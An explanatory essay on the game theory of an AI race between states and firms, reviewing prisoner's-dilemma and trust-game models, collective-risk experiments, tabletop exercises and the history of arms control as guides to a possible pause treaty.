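In a trust game, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. Game theorists usually call it a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who doubts his partner goes for the rabbit, though both would rather have the stag.

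An invented example shows how the same technology can produce either game. Its numbers are only illustrative. Countries A and B are equally good at AI. Each can race, or pause until it can build superintelligence safely. If both do the same, each wins half the time, but a country that races beats one that pauses 80% of the time. A winner that paused has a safe system. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of it, which is a catastrophe for both countries. Winning safely scores 1, losing to a safe winner scores 0, and a catastrophe costs each country C. So C measures how much worse catastrophe is than defeat, with the difference between defeat and victory as the unit. A's average scores are:

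| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.5 | 0.2 − 0.12C |
| A races | 0.68 − 0.12C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If A races alone, for instance, it wins 80% of the time and keeps control in 85% of those cases, which gives 0.68. In the other 15% of its wins, or 12% of all cases, A suffers a catastrophe with loss C. If A pauses alone, it wins 20% of the time, and the risk of catastrophe is still 12% because B is racing.

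When C is below 1.5, A does better by racing whatever B does. When C is 1, for example, racing gives A 0.56 instead of 0.5 if B pauses, and 0.275 instead of 0.08 if B races. The same is true for B, so they face a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and get 0.275, though each would get 0.5 if both paused.

When C is between 1.5 and 7.5, the countries are in a trust game. For example, when C is 5 and B pauses, A gets 0.5 by pausing and 0.08 by racing. If B races instead, A gets −0.4 by pausing and −0.325 by racing. The situation is therefore stable if both countries pause or if both race, because neither gains by changing course alone.

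If C is above 7.5, A does better by pausing even if B races. In that case, pausing lowers A's chance of a safe win from 42.5% to 20%, but it also lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 12%. The threshold is 7.5 because the 22.5-point drop in A's chance of a safe win is 7.5 times the 3-point drop in the chance of catastrophe.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a treaty has to make cheating worse for each side than complying, since each would otherwise cheat even if it fully trusted the other to comply. In a trust game, the treaty mainly has to reassure each side that the other will pause, and neither has to be certain. With C at 2, A should pause if it thinks B is at least 73% likely to pause. With C at 5, a likelihood of about 15% is enough.

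Some leaders of AI companies have described preferences that match those in a trust game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Hassabis said, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. By November, Amodei was calling a pause undesirable as well as infeasible.

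### More rivals and unequal rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that most later ones build on. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The more precautions the winner took, the less likely its AI is to cause a disaster.

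More teams usually make disaster more likely, and so does more information. The table applies the paper's formulas to a case where the range of skill among the teams is twice the most a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. Each team in this case thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
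| Nobody's skill, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

A team has more reason to cut corners when it knows a rival is close behind, because doing so might decide the race, than when it knows nothing about any team's skill, including its own. If each team knows only its own skill, and skill matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams make disaster less likely, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals. Hostility between teams always makes disaster more likely. If each team minded a rival's success half as much, the 42% in the table would fall to 23%.

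The table uses the highest level of hostility that Armstrong and colleagues consider. In the worked example, a country that hated defeat that much would have a C of zero and would always race.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each either develop AGI at a normal pace or speed up by neglecting the risks. If being first is worth more than the perceived downside of hurrying, they are likely to hurry. If the downside is larger, they may still hurry, but cooperation becomes more stable. The report's main result is that the race can stop being a prisoner's dilemma. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

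But Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one of the two countries will develop AGI. This is the first premise of the race argument, that someone will build AGI whatever I do, and under it countries can choose only how carefully to build. A treaty that halted development would add the option of nobody building it.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher on an internet forum, describes a race in which each side can choose not to build superintelligence. If neither side builds it, nothing changes. If one builds it and keeps control, it gains as much as the other loses. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a side whose rival holds back should hold back too once the chance of catastrophe exceeds one in ten. In general, the threshold is 1/(1 + k), where catastrophe is k times as bad as winning is good.

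The post is partly a reply to a commentator, Hunter Ash, who argued that agreements on nuclear weapons are no guide to AI. He wrote that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them and retaliate if attacked, but a country that holds off on building superintelligence cannot retaliate against one that built it in secret. He concluded that deterrence would work only if the chance of catastrophe were well above 50%. By the post's formula, that is right only for someone who thinks catastrophe is at most as bad as victory is good. Ash's point about secrecy is stronger, because the worse it is to lose to a cheater, the more certain each side must be that the other is not cheating, even in a trust game.

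*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Edward Roussel and six co-authors, presents the most flexible of the simple models. The worked example above is a special case of it. The model has four variables: how far one country is ahead, how large the winner's advantage is, how bad a loss of control would be, and how uncertain the technology is. The results fall into four "worlds", including Preemption, where both countries race; Trust, where either both race or both pause; and Safe Harmony, where both pause.

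In the fourth world, Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races. Suppose A is stronger and wins 80% of the time when both countries do the same thing. If A pauses and B races, each has an even chance of winning. With the other numbers unchanged, both race when C is below 2.4 and both pause when it is above 3. Between those values, A pauses and B races. A already has a good chance of winning, so it gains less from cutting corners, while B is unlikely to win without doing so. In this world, a leader who pauses to set an example won't be followed. So far, though, American companies have led the AI race without pausing for long.

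Uncertainty about the technology favours restraint in this model because it makes cutting corners less likely to decide the race. When Roussel and colleagues double the uncertainty between two equal rivals, the lower limit of the trust game falls from about 1.6 to 0.8, and the upper limit from about 8.9 to 2.2. Their team includes Aguirre and Dung, both critics of racing, and Aguirre's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, has called for a ban on superintelligence. Anyone can check their algebra, but it takes judgement to decide whether the real world is above or below these limits.

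### Why a worse catastrophe might not stop a race

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a worse possible catastrophe would not make rivals more cautious, although it does in most of these models. In Tan's model, two countries are close to AGI, and each decides whether to deploy it first. The leader pays for the system and gets the prize if it is safe, while the follower gets almost nothing. If the system is unsafe, both suffer the same damage, so the damage cancels out when a country compares leading with following.

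Suppose AGI costs 1 to build and is 85% likely to be safe. By Tan's formulas, each country then prefers leading to following once the AGI is worth more than about 1.2, no matter how much damage it could do. But a country can expect to gain by deploying it only if it is worth at least 4.7 when the possible damage is 20, or at least 18.8 when the damage is 100. Tan calls the range between 1.2 and this higher threshold the "suicide region", and it widens as the possible damage grows. In this region, a rational country deploys AGI although it expects to lose by doing so.

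This gets worse when each side believes it is more careful than its rival. Suppose each country thinks its own system is 85% likely to be safe but its rival's only 75%. Each then has a further reason to go first, which grows with the damage it fears. If the damage is 20, it would deploy an AGI of no value just to stop its rival from deploying a more dangerous one. Tan calls this motive the "saviour premium" and cites Amodei, Musk and Altman as people who have reasoned this way. A company that fears catastrophe may therefore have more reason to hurry than one that does not.

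Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find something similar among companies, which divide limited resources between speed and safety. Once the market exceeds a critical size, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit companies whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Countries in the trust game above can also race despite a negative expected value. With C at 5, each country expects −0.325 when both race. Both would be better off if neither raced, but a country that stopped alone would expect −0.4.

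These results differ from the finding that a large enough C makes pausing the better choice even against a racing rival. They differ because the models make different assumptions about whether one side's restraint lowers the total risk. In the worked example, a country that races beats one that pauses 80% of the time, so A's restraint lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15% to 12%, and a large enough C makes that reduction worth more than the prize. If the racing country always wins instead, then when B races, A gets 0.425 − 0.15C by racing and −0.15C by pausing. The risk is 15% either way, so C cancels and A should race however large C is.

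Even when it does not, C cancels out of A's decision only if B is going to race anyway. If B pauses, A gets 0.5 by pausing and 0.85 − 0.15C by racing, so it should pause once C is above about 2.3. The countries are then in a trust game, and C determines how confident each must be that the other will pause. With C at 5, A should pause if it thinks B is at least 52% likely to pause. With C at 10, the threshold falls to 27%.

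Tan assumes that the race is under way and that the opponent will speed up by default, while Abraham and colleagues consider the choice before the race begins. Tan's pessimistic result is correct for a country certain that its rival will race and would win if unopposed. But Tan goes too far in concluding that voluntary agreements to pause are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. In a trust game, an agreement can work by changing what each side expects the other to do.

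One side's restraint can lower the total risk in several ways. The side that holds back may still win, with a safer system. Its rival may feel less pressure and take more care, or may slow down because it has less to copy, as Chinese companies probably would. The loser's AI may also be dangerous, so having one fewer racer can reduce the risk. If each racing country carries a separate 15% risk, two carry almost 28% together. A should then pause if C is above about 2.8, even if B keeps racing and is then certain to win.

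### How much would the winner gain?

In the worked example, losing safely scores zero. Suppose it scored 0.5 instead, because the loser kept its independence and shared in the benefits. Racing would then be the better choice regardless of what B did only if C were below 0.25, and pausing would be the better choice regardless of what B did only if C were above 3.25. If losing safely scored 0.6 or more, racing against a country that paused would never be better than pausing.

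Whether racing is rational depends heavily on the size of the winner's advantage, and people disagree about that as much as about the danger. Tan assumes that the first country with AGI would dominate its rival economically and militarily. The best argument for this is that a superintelligence could improve itself, so a lead of a few months might grow. It could also find ways to disable the rival's computers or weapons before the rival had a comparable system.

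Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that it is far from obvious that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. With a rival only months behind, the winner might have too little time to turn better software into factories and weapons, and it would face opponents with nuclear weapons. The United States alone had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not come to rule the world. A superintelligence might be a much greater advantage than an atomic bomb, but its owner would still have to use it quickly against nuclear-armed states, at terrible risk to everyone.

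A decisive advantage is most plausible if AI improves itself very fast, but such AI would also be the hardest to control. An official who cites an enormous advantage for the winner as a reason to race should therefore also expect a higher chance of catastrophe. *The Manhattan Trap* argues more broadly that the assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence also imply that the race would be extremely dangerous. Someone could still expect the advantage without the danger, for example if they think AI systems will be easy to control however clever they become.

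Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the main benefit of racing is to stop an adversary from gaining a decisive advantage, and that an agreement holding both sides back would do the same. But a large winner's advantage also makes breaking the agreement more tempting. The harder it would be to recover from a rival's cheating, the more certain each side needs to be that it would detect the cheating in time.

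Tan proposes a windfall clause that would require the winner to share the gains. If the follower could count on half, no one would have a reason to go first. But a country that feared conquest would have to trust a newly all-powerful rival to keep sharing, so the clause seems better suited to companies, which courts can force to comply.

### When rivals can watch and respond

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their precautions once and cannot react to one another. Real companies and governments react all the time, which changes the effect of information. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading company's AI gets too far ahead of safety knowledge, both companies face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good.

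The companies in this model want only to keep earning money and do not care about humanity. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. When it is high, the companies pace themselves, and at levels in between, either outcome can be stable. Restraint works because each company can see what the other does. A company that starts racing gains a short lead, but its rival then races too, and both lose the safety they had.

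Slowing down alone does not always produce this result. In one numerical case, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then finds that the rival will not slow down, scores 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The loss is small, but enough to make a purely rational company race.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a company can hide a new model for a long time, it can build a large lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at intermediate levels of risk, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough. Outside evaluators who could see unreleased models would therefore have some value for rivals as well as the public.

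In *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent, Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens when each company thinks the other might be a type that never stops, whatever the danger. If each thinks this likely enough, they always race to disaster, even if both would have preferred to stop. With moderate trust, faster monitoring can at first do harm, because each company waits for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Once monitoring is fast enough, stopping becomes stable again.

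So more information helps rivals who have time to respond to it, but near the end of the race they may not have time. Tan worries that a country that learned its rival was about to deploy AGI would rush out its own unsafe system in self-defence. This is the same problem that Armstrong and colleagues describe, since knowing that the race is close makes a last gamble more attractive. An agreement would be easier to keep if it stopped both sides well before that point.

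### Odds that nobody knows

The worked example takes the 15% risk from Roussel and colleagues, who based it on surveys of AI researchers. In one of those surveys, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The right choice depends heavily on the level of risk, so the next table varies it and keeps everything else in the example the same.

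| Chance that racing ends in catastrophe | Racing is always better if C is below | Pausing is always better if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.5 | 147.5 |
| 5% | 6.5 | 27.5 |
| 15% | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 30% | 0.25 | 2.5 |

Someone might think that the gap between defeat and extinction is 30 times as large as the gap between victory and defeat. They can still rationally race if they put the chance of extinction at 1%, but at 15% they should pause even if nobody else does. Much of the disagreement over whether racing is rational is therefore about how dangerous AI is.

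It also matters whether the two sides agree about the danger. Suppose C is 10, A thinks the chance is 15% and B thinks it is 1%. A will pause and B will race, whatever the other does. Better verification would not help, because B would race even if it trusted A completely. A would have to change B's mind about the danger, pay it to stop, or threaten it. Most of the models leave this case out by giving both sides the same beliefs. A treaty therefore depends as much on whether Washington and Beijing see the danger in the same way as on whether they trust each other.

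### Who is doing the calculating?

Treating the United States and China as two players in a game leaves out most of the people who make the decisions. Roussel and colleagues admit this, citing an American president who must think about the next election while weighing dangers that may be further away. A government can also be in a trust game abroad while its companies are in a prisoner's dilemma at home.

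When several companies are racing, restraint by one achieves much less than a rule that binds them all. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies moving from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule binding all three would stretch it to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. If only one company follows the rule, the others slow down, but not to the pace the rule would set.

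Most of the difference comes from the contest for the prize. But Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an AI Futures Project scenario, and then set the companies' sensitivity to competition so that they would choose the racing speed already assumed. The model therefore can't show that rivalry explains the present pace. It can only estimate how much a common rule could achieve if rivalry does, and its exact figures deserve little weight.

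These models may also help explain why companies that race ask for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors point out that a company can want rules that bind all companies for selfish reasons, because the rules let it spend more on safety without falling behind.

The people in charge may also give catastrophe a different weight from the one in the models. A commenter on the forum post about the prisoner's dilemma points out that superintelligence, if it came soon, could let an individual live more or less for ever instead of dying of old age. An ageing founder who believed this might accept a risk that would appal a young parent. Rendall and colleagues think officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they found falling behind a rival unacceptable. In the worked example, such officials have a low C. Game theory can show what follows from that preference, but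 not whether it is wrong. In experiments with shared disasters, people sometimes behave quite differently from what such calculations predict.

The benefits and harms of racing also fall on different people. A founder who wins the race gets wealth and influence, and a president who wins it gets a place in history. Most citizens would gain much less from victory but would suffer the whole catastrophe, so C is higher for them. A gamble that makes sense for the people in charge may therefore be a bad one for everybody else.

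## Do people hold back in experiments where everyone can lose everything?

People in laboratory games usually hold back if they can communicate and know exactly how much restraint will prevent a shared disaster. If they have to guess how much is enough, they usually fail to prevent it. Most of these experiments come from research on climate change, but researchers have also begun to run games about AI races, and officials have acted out such races in role-playing exercises. The games and exercises show how people behave when they don't have to follow the formal models' calculations.

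### Paying to avoid a probable loss

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. The target was €120, so a fair share was €20 per player. If the group reached the target, everyone kept the money they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing all of that money, depending on the group, and they knew the chance from the start.

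| Chance of loss if the group fails | Average left if nobody pays | Left if everyone pays a fair share | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk was 10%, paying was a bad deal, and unsurprisingly every group failed. When it was 90%, everyone would have been much better off if their group had succeeded, yet half the groups still narrowly missed the target. A player who expects the others to make up the difference can save money by paying less, but the fund falls short if several players do this.

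The median AI researcher in the AI Impacts survey also put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10%, but the students were risking only pocket money. Giving up €20 for certain to avoid a 10% chance of losing €40 makes no sense, whereas it could make very good sense to give up some years of AI progress to avoid a 10% chance of extinction.

### When people know where the danger begins

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had more success with groups of ten students. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for a common pool. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip in the pool earned each member 5 cents. If the pool held fewer than 150 chips at the end, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but were free to break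 their pledges.

Without the €15 penalty, this would be a prisoner's dilemma, because even the cheapest chip costs its buyer 10 cents and earns that buyer only 5. With the penalty and a known threshold, a player's best choice depends on what the others do. If the other nine players contribute 15 chips each, the pool holds 135, and the tenth player can bring it to the required 150 by contributing 15 more. Those chips cost €6, earn the player back 75 cents and prevent a loss of €15, so they are worth buying. If the other nine contribute nothing, the tenth can't reach 150 alone and should contribute nothing. This is a trust game, in which the players' main problem is to coordinate, and pledges help because nobody has much reason to break them.

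Eight of the ten groups reached the threshold of 150. Ten more groups knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, and all ten succeeded. In both versions, 98% of players contributed at least as much as they had pledged. Each failure happened because a single player contributed far less than promised, so even a group that cooperates well can be vulnerable to one cheat.

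Uncertainty about the loss probably mattered so little because even the smallest possible loss, €10, was greater than the cost of a fair share. Governments could likewise disagree about whether uncontrolled AI would kill everyone or only cause enormous damage, and still all want to avoid it. But the students all knew they would lose money if they crossed the threshold, whereas a government might doubt that AI is dangerous at all.

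Communication may be one reason why these groups did better than those in the experiment by Milinski and colleagues, which had no stage for proposals and pledges. Another experiment, *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, also found that communication led to better results, even in culturally mixed groups. Communicating helped cooperative players keep contributing when their group had fallen behind, but had no effect on committed free riders.

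### When they have to guess

Barrett and Dannenberg told another ten groups only that the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200 chips. A computerised wheel picked the exact number after everyone had contributed. All ten groups suffered the loss, and only one had contributed enough to have any chance (7%) of avoiding it. Ten further groups knew neither the threshold nor the size of the loss. Three of them contributed enough to have a chance of between 9% and 20%, but all ten suffered the loss. Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided the loss, compared with none of the 20 that didn't.

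On average, the players who had to guess the threshold proposed a target of 166 chips, compared with about 150 in the groups that knew it, but they contributed only 77. About four in five gave less than they had pledged. They had used their proposals and pledges largely to encourage others to contribute.

Their incentives explain most of this. Once the pool holds more than 100 chips, each extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to each player, and the chip also earns each of them 5 cents. The group therefore gains €2 from a chip that costs €1, and it ought to buy all 200. But the buyer gets back only 20 cents. If nobody buys the expensive chips, the pool can't get past 100 and disaster is certain, so even the cheap chips aren't worth their price and the players are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

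Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) then tested how precisely people need to know the threshold, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. They calculated that cooperation should be stable if the range of possible thresholds was no wider than about 16 chips, and should collapse above that. They tested ten groups for each range.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
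|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 (the other six had at least a 30% chance) | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The first and last rows match the 2012 figures exactly, so they probably come from the same groups and don't count as a repeat of the experiment. The three rows in between are new and strongly support the prediction.

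### Nobody knows where AI becomes uncontrollable

The AI race resembles the version of the game that groups lost. Nobody knows how capable AI would have to be for people to lose control of it. A company that trains a slightly better model keeps most of the profit, while everyone shares the small increase in risk. Its managers can sincerely believe the industry should stop well short of the danger and still think their own next model is unlikely to be the one people lose control of.

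Better tests for dangerous capabilities would narrow the uncertainty, but perhaps not by enough. In the experiment, reducing the range from 100 chips to 20 did not save any group. Anthropic had trouble telling whether its models had crossed even the thresholds it had written itself.

The same results can be read more hopefully, because people can tolerate more uncertainty when they have more to lose. By Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, cooperation can be stable in their game if the loss to each player, in euros, is at least 0.95 times the width of the range in chips. For the widest range, that means a loss of €95 instead of €15. Extinction is surely much worse relative to a pause than losing €15 is relative to paying €1 for a chip. Leaders who feared extinction might therefore cooperate without knowing where the danger begins, much as a large enough C made restraint possible in the worked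 example of the two countries. But Barrett and Dannenberg did not test a loss of that size, and leaders who think the danger is slight would have the same incentives as the students who failed.

Warning people about a dangerous threshold can increase cooperation even when its location is uncertain. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, people cooperate most when they know the threshold, less when it is uncertain, and least when there is none.

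A treaty could set a precise limit on AI development, but this would not have the same effect as a precise threshold for disaster. A government that went slightly over the limit would probably face no consequences unless the other parties punished it. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend such penalties when the natural threat is too vague, and cite the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

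The students could not punish anyone. They also contributed only once, without inspections, so nobody could respond to cheating. Governments can inspect, punish and respond, which is a reason to expect them to do better than the students. But a government that cheats on an AI treaty might gain power over the others, which no student could do by letting the group fail.

### An experiment with a race in it

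In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), about 340 people competed in pairs in a simulated race. In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately but raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. A player who always chose the unsafe option faced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback, depending on the version of the game.

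The researchers found no difference in how safely people played when the maximum risk was 90% rather than 60%, although they had predicted safer play at 90%. Players often chose the unsafe option even at 90%. People's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either, contrary to what the researchers had expected.

The opponent's behaviour mattered much more. In the fullest statistical models, players had nearly twice the odds of making an unsafe choice if their opponent had just made one. Players who made an unsafe choice in the first round were also more likely to make one later.

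The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. After a round in which both players had chosen safely, the odds of a player making an unsafe choice fell by about a quarter for each step the player was ahead, but this result was barely statistically significant. The pattern disappeared, and may have reversed, when the player had just made an unsafe choice. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these effects after their main predictions had failed, so the effects need to be tested again in a new experiment.

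If people do mostly copy their opponents, visible restraint or recklessness by one side could spread. That fits a trust game better than a prisoner's dilemma. But a setback in this experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The climate games have a shared disaster but no race, so neither kind of experiment combines the two as the real situation does.

### Officials and experts play the race

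Role-playing exercises combine the race with the shared disaster, though with much less scientific control. The best-known is Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game with cards and dice that academics have been developing since 2019. Players act as government leaders from countries such as the United States and China, or as executives of companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. All are trying to develop AI powerful enough to transform the world.

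*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games run over four years. The companies in these games generally ended up racing each other. Players acting as executives stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it a low priority inside their firms, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). International agreements came up repeatedly, but players kept having trouble making them hold. Good outcomes depended heavily on cooperation between states, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

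The facilitators reported patterns they noticed while running the games, which is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. They also helped design the game, and some of them study catastrophic risk professionally. If the rules make hurried AI dangerous, games in which players hurry will tend to end badly, so the exercise cannot show that a real race would end in disaster. It is somewhat better evidence that people given these roles will race, although they might behave differently if they had real companies to lose.

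RAND has run a larger set of exercises about AGI. Girven, who described them for RAND, counted 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios, with players from government, research and industry. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six of those runs, in which the players had to advise the American president. They first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then an American company announced that it had passed a threshold it regarded as AGI, and asked the government for help.

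Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or obstruct China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country with AGI would gain an advantage over the other favoured a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by cutting short its usual procedures. Players with the same information thus recommended opposite policies, much as the formal models would predict.

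The scenario may have made racing look more reasonable than it is, because it began with a Chinese crash programme, and nobody has found such a programme in reality. The players also advised only one side, so the exercise could not test whether China would have held back if the other side did.

RAND has also run exercises in Europe on AI safety and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report that governments needed to cooperate across borders but negotiated too slowly to do so during the crisis, and had to rely on whatever information the AI developer chose to share. Governments that wait until a real emergency to negotiate could easily have the same problems, though the designers of these exercises decided how fast the emergency unfolded.

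## When have states agreed to give up a dangerous technology?

Since 1945 states have agreed to give up or limit several dangerous technologies, including chemical and biological weapons and the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. They mostly kept these agreements when they had little use for the technology or had a substitute, and when cheating was easy to spot. No treaty has yet stopped a technology that the leading states thought would decide who dominated the world, and many officials believe superintelligence will decide that.

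### Why arms control is rare

Jervis (1978) explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* why even states that only want to be left alone may arm against each other. Much of what makes one state safer makes others less safe, a problem scholars call the security dilemma. Before the First World War, Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also seize Germany's colonies and trade. A state that arms for defence can frighten its neighbour into arming too, and then take the neighbour's response as proof of hostile intentions.

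Jervis gives an early example of the race argument in a footnote. A British army memo of 1903 compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built railways towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author favoured building, because Britain would waste some money if both built but would be much worse off if only Russia did. He did not mention that neither might build.

Jervis thought states were more likely to cooperate if they could survive being cheated, because they could then wait for clear evidence before reacting. When Americans debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, its opponents thought the United States was strong enough to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a while, but its supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. Cooperation is also easier when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, as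 a fort differs from a bomber. This distinction is hard to draw for AI, since a system that finds security flaws can help repair or exploit them.

Inspections ought to remove much of the fear, so it is puzzling that states don't simply let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspectors who see enough to prove that a state is complying may also see enough to help an enemy attack it. In their model, one state is tempted to arm in secret and another monitors it. The tempted state gets a reward, S, for complying. Arming costs k, has a probability λ of succeeding in each period, and brings a gain, G, if it succeeds. If it has not yet succeeded, monitoring exposes it with probability τ. Leaving aside the discount for future gains, the state will comply if:

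[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward the state can expect to lose by cheating, since its rival will find out either from monitoring or when the new weapon appears. The right side is what the state can expect to gain by cheating. Suppose S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1. If λ is 10%, monitoring has to catch at least 44% of unfinished cheating. If the weapon is easier to build and λ is 15%, monitoring has to catch at least 76%. Suppose also that the rival could learn how to win a war from any inspections good enough to catch more than 60%. A deal is then possible when λ is 10% but not when it is 15%.

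Coe and Vaynman find this problem in several periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see. They could not agree to limit air forces, because factories could switch quickly from civilian aircraft to bombers. Inspectors could have checked the factories, but the British Admiralty feared that inspections would reveal how few supplies Britain had. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but Saddam Hussein still kept inspectors out of his palaces and security offices because the United States was trying to overthrow him and could use what the inspectors learned. American officials took this as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

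In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Americans had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they could not accept such inspections themselves. They later proposed monitoring a single missile factory with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the secrets of other missiles. The Soviet Union also had a new leader by then, Mikhail Gorbachev. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book, summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, that uncertainty caused by this kind of political change can make arms control possible.

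### Three attempts to control nuclear weapons

On 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch, the American representative on a new UN commission for atomic energy, told its members that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Under his plan, an international authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. It would be illegal for a country to have its own enrichment plant, so inspectors would not need to work out whether one was peaceful. The plan was based on an American government report written a few months earlier with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer.

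According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original report relied on openness and cooperation more than on immediate punishment. Baruch added penalties that no state could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first. The LessWrong post *you need to know about the baruch plan* describes the American offer as intrusive inspections in return for a "pinky promise" to disarm later. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained when the commission approved the plan in December 1946, and negotiations dragged on until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

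Each side would have had to trust the other during the transition, and neither did. Stalin was already hurrying to build a bomb, so he might have refused any version. Still, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude from this period that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, a compilation of such lessons, lists a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of international crisis as circumstances that help.

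The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was much more modest. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Fallout from their tests had been reaching their own citizens, including through children's milk, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened both superpowers. They also discussed a ban on underground tests, but the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and the Soviets would allow no more than three. An opinion article in The New Indian Express points out that the treaty left out underground tests because states could not detect them from a distance, as they could atmospheric tests.

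The three states kept the agreement with few lapses and the fallout declined, but the arms race continued. They moved their tests underground, and both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. France and China did not sign and tested in the atmosphere after the treaty, China until 1980.

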